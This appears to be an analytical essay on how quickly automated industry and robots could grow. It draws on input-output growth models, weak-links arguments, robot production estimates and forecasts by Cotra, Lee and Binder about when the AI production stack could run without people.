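A task that takes little labour can still stop all production if it isn't done. Replacing worn seals is a tiny part of the labour in a chip factory, but an etch tool can't run for long without it. Labour shares also don't measure delays that have little to do with labour. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* guesses that AI with human-level abilities would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20–30%. The guess is based on personal experience and reading about how long fabs take to expand, and the essay acknowledges that companies keep much of the relevant information private.

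Timothy B. Lee and Binder expect much the same work to be left for people, but they draw different conclusions. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee predicts that specialised machines will do 95–99% of a typical job, while a person carries parts to the machine, repairs it or unloads the self-driving truck. Binder treats a remainder of that size as a minor limit on growth, while Lee concludes that people will keep an essential role. Both can be right, because if 3% of the work remained, the same workforce could support 33 times the output, but production would still stop if the people left.

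Lee also doubts that machines spread quickly once they can do a job. Six years before the conversation, he had watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown much larger, but they still aren't. Lee wasn't sure exactly why, but suspected a mix of reliability, maintenance labour and thin profits. Even a correct inventory of what machines can do wouldn't show how soon they would be worth using.

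### How many people does AI depend on?

Binder's inventory gives shares of the work in an imaginary economy. Ajeya Cotra has called for a detailed map of the real AI production stack, showing how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to keep millions of AI systems running. Her own guess for the number of workers is tens of millions. With such a map, researchers could track how that number fell over time.

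Parts of such a map exist. Globaia's map covers 15 countries and includes a confidence rating for each claim, based on how many independent sources support it. Adding the number of workers at every stage to a map like this would give the count Cotra wants.

Other researchers have counted workers at particular stages. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that AI data centres will require between 63,000 and more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople in the United States by 2030. Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026) reports that building a large data centre takes thousands of workers, but running it often takes only dozens to a few hundred. These figures leave out the people who make the chips, mine the metals and maintain the grid.

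Input-output tables could fill much of that gap. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains how economists can use them to estimate the jobs that a data centre supports, including those at its suppliers. Other methods usually give lower numbers because they subtract the jobs that workers would otherwise have had. The higher number is more useful for Cotra's purpose because the data centre still needs an electrician who would otherwise have wired a warehouse.

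The American economy employs about five people for every $1 million of annual output, and the world economy employs about 30. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on building and running AI systems, a crude estimate from those averages would be between 5 million and 30 million jobs. The lower part of that range is more likely, because much of the money goes to chip companies with high profits and few workers.

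This method counts only the share of each person's work that the AI industry pays for. If a copper mine sold 1% of its output to the AI industry, the calculation would include 1% of its miners. But the mine might need most of its crew to produce any copper. The miners also need food, electricity and doctors. A count of everyone whose absence would eventually stop AI could therefore be several times larger. Cotra's estimate of tens of millions is a reasonable guess.

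The answer also depends on how long the AI systems have to last. Their processors wear out after about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group, so the systems could run for the first few years without new chips if people kept the power on and repaired the servers. After that they would need every part of the chip industry, though not necessarily at its present size. If the stock of AI chips were doubling every year and each chip lasted six years, keeping the stock constant would take about a third of current production.

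Lee also says "tens of millions", but his figure is for the halfway stage in which AI systems direct people through earpieces. He says the number could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

Cotra's concern about a small group keeping AI running applies once that work needs only thousands or hundreds of people. If the stack behind AI needs 30 million people today and machines took over 97% of the work, it would still need 900,000 people at its present size. Machines would have to do 99.99% of the work to reduce that number to 3,000.

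## How fast a self-building industry could grow: economic models

Economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate how fast industry could grow if machines did all of this work, including building more machines. Some find that output could double every year or so. Others expect growth to speed up only slightly for decades, mostly because they assume more of the work would still need people.

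Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe one possible sequence in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In this sequence, AI systems first direct human workers, then robot factories build more robots, and eventually much smaller machines copy themselves even faster.

### More output without robots

AI-directed labour needs better software but no new robots. As in Cotra and Lee's halfway stage, workers would wear cameras and take advice from an AI system, which would also adjust the plan as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much more these workers could produce by multiplying three rough gains.

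| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | In mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are roughly 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People move to manual work when AI takes over office jobs |

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about ten. The notes to its forum version define the very best workers as those three standard deviations above average, or about one in 740, so AI advice would have to make an ordinary worker that good.

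The gains probably overlap, since good workers are part of what makes a firm productive. Firms also differ in equipment and location, which advice can't change quickly. And doubling the number of workers won't double output if they share the same machines. If the gains were 1.5, 2 and 1.2 times instead, output would rise less than fourfold. That would still be a lot, because an economy growing at 2% a year takes 70 years to quadruple. The gain could be larger in poor countries, because their firms have further to catch up.

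The gain would vary between industries too. A building site short of skilled electricians could gain a great deal from AI instruction. A chip factory whose most important tools are already busy 95% of the time would gain much less from extra people.

### Robot factories and much smaller machines

There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so further growth would need machines that replace them. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast such machines could multiply.

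One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints both figures as billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.

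The other method estimates how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen this time and cheap AI engineering would shorten it, so they again arrive at about a year. They trust this method less. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Growth could then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years.

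The last stage is much more speculative. Small organisms usually reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit-fly populations can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think tiny machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But unlike insects, these machines would also have to make everything else industry needs. Living things grow quickly partly because they take in ready-made compounds. One commenter on the forum version estimated that making machines from rock takes about 100 times as much energy per kilogram.

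### How to calculate the fastest growth

The input-output tables behind Binder's task inventory also allow a more careful estimate for robot factories. Each product has four uses:

*output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption*

To find the fastest possible growth, economists set consumption to zero and look for the mix of industries in which everything grows at the same rate and nothing goes to waste. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this. For each product *i*,

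*xᵢ* = Σⱼ (*aᵢⱼ* + *dᵢⱼ* + *g* *kᵢⱼ*) *xⱼ*

Here *xⱼ* is the yearly output of industry *j*, and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of its output, industry *j* uses up *aᵢⱼ* of product *i*, needs *dᵢⱼ* to replace what wears out and has *kᵢⱼ* installed as equipment.

Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines, and labour is free. Making $1 of machines uses up $0.50 of materials. For each $1 of yearly output, the materials industry needs $2 of installed machines and the machine industry needs $1. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

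| | Materials industry | Machine industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $50 billion | $100 billion | |
| Machines installed | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Machines that wear out in a year | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

The machine makers use all $50 billion of materials. Of the $100 billion of machines they build, $20 billion replace worn-out ones. The other $80 billion add 40% to the stock of $200 billion. If each industry gets half of that $80 billion, both can grow by 40%. At a continuous rate of 40% a year, output doubles in 1.7 years (0.693 ÷ 0.40).

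Any other mix gives slower growth. If the economy made $75 billion of materials, a third would go unused, and the materials industry would tie up an extra $50 billion of machines. The stock would then grow by only 30%.

Robots count as additional equipment in this calculation. If they added 10% to the equipment each industry needed, the growth rate would fall from 40% to about 35%.

### Results for the American economy

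*The AI industrial explosion* applies this method to 398 American industries. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, output could double in 1.1 years. The table converts Binder's growth rates to doubling times, and each row adds one complication.

| What the calculation includes | Present hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
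| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Plus building delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Plus consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. It would double every nine months or so to 1.2 years before accounting for consumption, and every 1.2 to 2.2 years after. The slower end is more realistic because etch chambers, furnaces and cutting tools all have to stop for maintenance.

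Robots have little effect on the doubling time as long as they are cheap. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs almost all the time. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

Binder assumes an average delay of one month before equipment is useful and six months before structures are. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders add the materials gradually. Growth would still be rapid if the average delay for structures were two years. The doubling time would then be about 1.4 years with round-the-clock operation, before the extra mining and energy costs.

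Consumption matters more. Davidson or Hadshar acknowledged in a reply to a reader that if people went on consuming about four-fifths of output, doublings could take five times as long as with full reinvestment. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment up. If two equally large economies could each grow 80% a year by reinvesting everything, one that did so would produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half.

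All these doubling times apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI became capable enough, and another two to double again.

The result doesn't depend on some peculiarity of American industry. The same free-labour calculation for 16 rich countries gives an average of 1.3 years.

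A more serious weakness is that the tables are in dollars and treat everything an industry sells as interchangeable. The model may treat a dollar of ordinary pumps and a dollar of EUV lithography machines as equally easy to double, but ASML makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year. Replying to comments as djbinder, Binder doubted that chips would be a bottleneck, because they are a small part of the equipment needed. He added that he hadn't looked in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector in the data.

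### How soon a robot pays for itself

Investors would care first about how quickly a robot earned back its price:

*payback time = price ÷ (hourly wage × hours worked per year × speed compared with a person)*

Binder values the work at $30 an hour and assumes the robot runs all 8,760 hours of the year, so it does about $260,000 worth of work annually. A $30,000 robot would then pay for itself in six weeks. The robots that carmakers have tested cost more, work more slowly and run for fewer hours.

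| Price | Speed compared with a person | Hours per year | Value of work per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Equal | 8,760 | $263,000 | 6 weeks |
| $100,000 | Equal | 8,760 | $263,000 | 4.6 months |
| $100,000 | Half | 8,760 | $131,000 | 9 months |
| $100,000 | Half | 4,380 | $66,000 | 18 months |

None of these figures includes repairs. If the slowest robot needed an hour of repairs by a $40-an-hour technician for every ten hours it ran, its payback time would rise from 18 to 25 months. A $30,000 robot that wore out after a month, the problem Musk described, would never pay for itself.

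The $30 wage is also today's price, and robots' work would sell for less once robots were plentiful. At $5 an hour, even the $30,000 robot would need about eight months to pay for itself. Falling prices could discourage investors, but they wouldn't change how fast the machines could physically multiply.

A simpler growth model shows how much the cost of a robot can matter. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap an AI worker must be for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year with no new technology. If the economy saves a share *s* of its output, and wear is negligible, the limit is

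*cost per worker* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

With 20% savings, the limit is about $15,000, which happens to match the paper's estimate of the computing cost. That estimate leaves out robot bodies. A $30,000 robot that does the work of four people adds $7,500 per worker, so the economy would have to save about 27% of its output. The $100,000 robot in the last row of the table does only about one full-time job, so the economy would have to save about 83%, which no country comes close to doing.

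### How far output can grow while people still do some jobs

Binder's growth rates depend on machines doing all the work. If people still do a share *r* of it, a fixed workforce limits output to 1/*r* times its original level, or ten times if *r* is 10% and a hundred times if *r* is 1%.

Both limits are large, but an economy that doubled every year would reach them quickly, growing tenfold in 3.3 years and a hundredfold in 6.6. To keep up that pace afterwards, it would have to halve the remaining human share every year. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last 5% of tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. But those tasks will be the hardest to automate, such as routing cables and finding bolts by touch.

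The limit is lower if few people can do the remaining jobs. If the last 5% of the work were a trade that only a tenth of the workforce could learn, output could at most double.

In other respects 1/*r* may be too strict, because it assumes that every task must grow in step with output. Erdil and Besiroglu allow extra work on some tasks to make up partly for a shortage of others. How easily this happens depends on a number σ (sigma), which is zero if it can't happen at all. If machines do unlimited amounts of the automated work, and all the freed workers and equipment move to the rest, output grows by a factor of

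(1/*r*)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks not automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

For a factory, σ is often close to zero. Extra software can't replace a missing vacuum seal, for example. σ is higher for a whole economy, because people can buy more of what has become cheap.

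Erdil and Besiroglu base their range for σ, roughly 0.45 to 0.87, on how easily firms replace labour with capital. This probably makes the range too high, because a firm that replaces a worker with a machine still needs the task done.

### The weak-links objection

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a lower value, 0.3, and find much smaller gains. They call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Software is about 2% of the American economy. They calculate that if AI could do all of that work in unlimited amounts, total output would rise by 2% or less. Unlimited automation of a third of the economy, roughly all the thinking work that people are now paid for, would raise output by only 18%.

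The 18% gain does not include what the freed workers do next. If they moved to the remaining tasks and expanded all of them by half, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80%. This is the main reason Binder's treatment of leftover jobs sounds so much more optimistic. Retraining could therefore matter almost as much as the technology.

Jones and Tonetti's long-run forecasts do assume that workers can move. If automation continues at its historical pace across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

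These forecasts depend on a rough measurement. The two economists asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many of those tasks machines did in each period. From this they calculated that, in private business, machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved ChatGPT's automation rates, the gap fell to 0.1 points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between the two groups. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the weak links but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than in even the fastest of these scenarios. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak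 links, so the large gains will come late.

The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast national income, which includes nursing and teaching, while Binder calculates how fast factories, mines and power plants could multiply. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten, caring for someone with dementia and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only rewiring has much to do with building more factories.

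Weak links would still limit growth within industry, however. A world with 100 times as many robot arms but the same number of people able to repair chipmaking tools would soon run short of chips.

### Energy, mines and regulation

Growth on this scale would use up the cheap oil. Companies have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil. According to *The AI industrial explosion*, building a second copy of all the world's buildings and equipment would take about half to two-thirds of what remains. The remaining oil could not support fivefold growth.

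An economy could switch to electricity instead, but power plants need a lot of equipment. The doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to about 1.4 with nuclear power, or 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, assuming plants run round the clock and not counting construction delays.

One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cited a review that found a solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make. A factory that ran on such panels and made its own could not double faster than that. Binder's 1.5 years is compatible only with the low end of this range. Newer panels generally take less time than older ones.

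Metals are less of a problem. The copper content of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and in an economy five times as large, each tonne would need about twice as much mining equipment. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses.

New mines are slow to open, though. Another commenter said that exploration and studies usually take more than a decade, followed by over four years for permits and construction. A co-author replied that an economy could start eight times as many mines every three years, so a long construction time need not limit growth. This argument works for construction but less well for exploration, because someone has to find the ore years before anyone is sure it will be needed.

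Governments could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the profits and military advantages would be so large. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers got both out anyway. But England was trying to keep its technology from other countries, not to limit its use at home. Many countries have held back nuclear power for decades. Giant mines and factories are also much harder to hide than blueprints.

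Binder replies that one permissive country would be enough, since it would soon outproduce the others. But that country would need access to the whole supply chain, and many of the stages that go into AI are each controlled by a single company or country.

Adoption may be slow even where it is legal. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* notes that electricity took about 50 years to spread through the American economy. Binder thinks AI workers will spread faster, more like newly arrived skilled workers than a new kind of machine. The argument is convincing for software, which anyone can copy, but somebody still has to build and install each robot.

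### What the calculation takes for granted

The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. The comment is fair, because his model assumes that AI systems and robots that can replace every worker already exist, and the input-output tables don't show whether or when they will be invented.

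Binder, writing as djbinder, said he assumes that the necessary research is finished and that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. He accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needed 1,000 times as much, though he expects computing costs to fall quickly.

His calculation helps rebut the narrower claim that factories and mines could not physically multiply so fast even if robots did all the work. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right, but considers whether it will happen a question about technology, not economics.

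## When industry could run without people: forecasts and their record

Binder's growth rates apply only once AI systems and robots can do every job. Ajeya Cotra thinks the AI industry could reach that point. In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably keep running and growing for centuries.

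Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance that industry could run without people within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, or about 2076, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree more about machines than about intelligence. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI systems could do the necessary thinking within ten years. He expects an AI system could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people.

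### Why Cotra expects it within about ten years

Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra thinks the robots aren't useful yet mainly because their control software is poor. Laboratory results partly support her. Training on recordings of people made Figure's robots far more successful in unfamiliar homes, without any change to their hands. But Figure's forearm failures at BMW and Tesla's trouble with hands suggest that better software won't be enough.

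Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the many odd jobs that nobody would build a special machine for. She compares this with software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together because their training covered all three. Robots haven't clearly become this general. Figure's robots could work in unfamiliar homes, but only on three chores they had already learned.

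Demand for AI chips gives companies a reason to pay for automation. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She argues that AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and that they could take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly.

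A couple of years seems a short time for factories to start running without people. Samsung doesn't plan to put its new robots into fabs until 2028, and Micron plans to open fabs from 2030 with thousands of staff. Mines and power lines would probably take even longer.

Cotra's dates also depend on AI research being automated first. In Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that within a couple of years AI systems will just barely be able to do this research without people. She guesses that they will matter more to the research than people do about two years later, and will do it better without people within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Automating the research would take about five years on this timeline, leaving roughly another five for the mines, fabs and power plants.

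For self-sufficient AI to exist by 2036, the software must be good enough, the robots must be durable enough, factories must build enough of them, and companies must install them throughout the AI production stack. If these four conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 84% for the chance of meeting all four to reach 50%. But very capable AI would help with all four, and that link makes Cotra's forecast easier to defend.

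Her forecast also includes a path without ordinary robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that even very intelligent systems could invent such machines quickly, and evidence from today's factories can't settle that disagreement.

### How long it would take to build enough robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at the manufacturing part of that problem. They estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the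 robots for research or marketing.

They then suppose that robots become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, and that demand is almost unlimited. In earlier emergencies, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, sudden demand made annual production grow about 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

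The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. Today's entire supply would equip about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that output could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. More dexterous hands would reduce those numbers, since they could triple the number of gearboxes each robot needs.

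If output then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million six to nine years after the breakthrough and a billion after nine to twelve. That is somewhat faster than Lee expects, but he counts from a prototype, while Denain and Rivière count from a robot that already works well enough to sell. They also assume that people run the factories, so growth in the later years could be faster if robots helped to build robots.

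The AI production stack might need far fewer than 100 million robots. If it depends on 30 million people today, and each robot does the work of four people by working around the clock at human speed, 7.5 million robots would be enough. At half speed, it would take 15 million. Factories could build that many in roughly three to six years, so Cotra's date is possible if useful robots arrive by the early 2030s. The real number would be higher, because the work is spread around the world and a robot can be in only one place.

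Robot costs should fall as output grows. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts with a price of $100,000 and production of about 10,000 robots a year, and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, a robot would cost around $11,000 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Lee accepts that costs follow a fairly predictable curve once production takes off, but he is more worried about repairs.

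### Why Lee expects it to take decades

A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee says a robot wouldn't pay for itself if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. No maker has yet published evidence that its humanoids last for years of factory work.

A short life would matter less if robots could build one another, though it would still be a serious obstacle if they lasted only weeks. BYD's employees work roughly 450 hours per vehicle, including time spent on many of the parts. Suppose a robot took as much labour to build, and other robots did that work at human speed. A robot that lasted a month at 20 hours a day would work for 600 hours, so replacing it would take three-quarters as much work as it had done. For a robot that lasted three years, the share would be only 2%.

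Lee also argues that machines spread slowly even after they work. His examples are Starship's delivery robots and the driverless taxi company Waymo. He says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Waymo, then a Google project, first carried a passenger on public roads without a driver in 2015. By May 2024 its cars were giving 50,000 paid rides a week. They now give more than half a million, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That is a tenfold rise in two and a half years, though the number has only about doubled since April 2025. Uber handles more than 200 million trips and deliveries a week, about 400 times as many. If Waymo kept growing tenfold every two and a half years, it would reach Uber's current volume in about 2033,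 18 years after that first ride.

This fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years well. Growth may also be uneven. In November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A robot in a fenced-off factory wouldn't pose the same risks to the public or need the same permits. But Waymo started with cars that were already cheap to repair and lasted for years, and humanoid makers don't have a robot like that.

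The roboticist Rodney Brooks also uses Waymo to argue that scaling up is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. His own ride ended in the wrong place after more than 20 minutes on a call with customer support.

Lee also expects people to keep the last 1–5% of a typical job, because a specialised machine with a human helper costs less than a humanoid. Most automation in warehouses, car plants and fabs follows this pattern, but that doesn't prove the pattern will last, since until recently no general-purpose robot could have done the helper's work at any price. Cotra also expects specialised machines to replace many of the people, but accepts that the final few per cent may require humanoids or something more exotic.

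### Other forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future that the group recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even so, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. He describes people living in apartment buildings that large numbers of robots built in the previous few years.

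Governments in the scenario also limit robot production and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), confine AI-assisted growth to closely monitored economic zones. The scenario therefore implies that robots could do most physical work by the mid-2030s without a maximum effort, which is close to Cotra's view. But *Introducing Plan A* gives such an agreement only a 5–20% chance. The timetable also depends on very fast progress in AI, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

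Some people in the robot business expect even faster change. Tom's Guide reported that the chief executive of Neura Robotics, a German robot maker, told an interviewer that robots would take over every physical task in "the next two to five years". Cosima du Pasquier, whose start-up works on robots' sense of touch, told Fortune (2025) that humanoids still have "a very, very big hill to climb". Both have a commercial interest in their claims, since Neura sells robots and du Pasquier's company is selling something robots lack. Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040.

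On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the questions are narrower.

- Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* has an estimate of August 2030, from 19 forecasters.
- Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* asks about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. The probability was 74% in July 2026, up from 45% the previous October.
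- Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) has an estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for housework before 2031.

All of these are much easier than self-sufficiency. Building a computer from finished parts, for instance, takes a tiny fraction of the work of making the parts. Unitree's G1 robot costs $13,500, which nearly meets the price condition in the second question, so the harder part is learning from video.

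Opinion is more evenly divided on household robots. In December 2025, the prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance that this would happen before 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance that 2030 would most resemble a scenario in which robots can navigate homes and do basic tasks. That scenario also includes AI systems that run semi-autonomous laboratories, so the 47% isn't for the robots alone.

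### What robot makers promised

Tesla has made more dated promises about humanoids than almost any other company. When it announced Optimus in 2021, a person in a robot suit stood in for the machine, and in 2022 the company had to wheel the robot into its presentation, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2023 Musk said humanoid robots might eventually outnumber people, but nobody can score that prediction because he gave no date. The table lists promises that people can check.

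| Date of promise | What Musk promised or expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Kept |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | Missed: none were doing useful work in January 2026 |
| April 2024 | Possible sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | Missed: now expected around the end of 2027 |
| July 2024 | "Hopefully" high production for other companies in 2026 | Missed |
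| January 2025 | 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed: output was still a few dozen a week in spring 2026 |
| December 2026 | Useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

In April 2024, Tesla's sales of robots to other companies were forecast to begin in 20 months. In December 2026 the forecast was about 13 months, so the expected wait had shortened by only seven months in 31 months. At that rate, deliveries would begin in about 2031. Two forecasts are weak evidence for a trend, though, and Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024.

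Other companies have missed targets by similar margins. In 2011 the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn said the company would have a million robots within three years, but in 2016 it had about 40,000. Agility aims to build 10,000 Digit robots a year at its factory but builds about 150 to 500, according to Denain and Rivière.

China did better. In 2023 its government called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025, and Unitree alone delivered more than 5,500 in 2025. Promises that humanoids would do useful work have a much worse record.

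Sceptics have also made mistakes. State of AI, an annual review of the field, says it was right to doubt humanoids as a product but wrong about investment in them. That investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025.

### Do people underestimate robots as they underestimated AI?

Forecasts of AI itself have mostly been too cautious. Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

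This record is a good reason to expect robot software to improve faster than most people think. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, completed most of Benjie Holson's list of hard household tasks within months. The record is a much weaker reason to expect durable robot hands soon. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in a day, but engineers need much longer to find out whether a gear will last through three years of work, even if they speed up the wear in a laboratory.

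Forecasters have sometimes underestimated hardware too. The International Energy Agency's projections for solar power were repeatedly too low during the 2010s. But solar panels already worked reliably, and each fall in price brought more buyers. The comparison suggests that people may expect humanoids to become useful too soon, and then underestimate how fast they will spread. If so, Lee could be right about the next few years and still have set his final date decades too late.

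### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds over the next two or three years.

| What to watch | Latest value |
|---|---|
| Humanoids built | About 16,000 in 2025 |
| Cost of a humanoid | About $35,000 in materials for a Chinese model in 2025, and $90,000–$100,000 to build a Western pilot model |
| Durability and repair | No published lifetime, and Tesla was still trying in October 2026 to keep robots from wearing out after a month |
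| Quality of hands | No common measure, though Google DeepMind's newest model succeeded 96% of the time with car parts at Mercedes and 52% of the time with a dustpan |
| Share of the AI production stack automated | Never measured, but Cotra guesses that it still needs tens of millions of people |

The costs come from Bank of America figures in Fortune (2026). The bank expects humanoid shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, and the cost of materials for a Chinese model to fall below $17,000. The 2030 figure is slightly below what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand.

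Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is mainly cost, which mass production can reduce; otherwise, engineers still have to invent something. She also said she would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics made no progress at all. The results from Figure and DeepMind in autumn 2026 show that progress hasn't stopped.

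Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. The number doing paid work would be a better test than the number built. State of AI also suggests watching whether customers renew their contracts, how often people have to intervene and how much maintenance the robots need.

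Lee and Cotra disagree about what it would mean if robots improved quickly but few were humanoids. Lee would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra would look at how much of the stack still needed people, whatever the robots' shape. Her measure is better for this purpose, because a wheeled robot with good hands could replace many of the human helpers Lee expects to remain without appearing in a count of humanoids.
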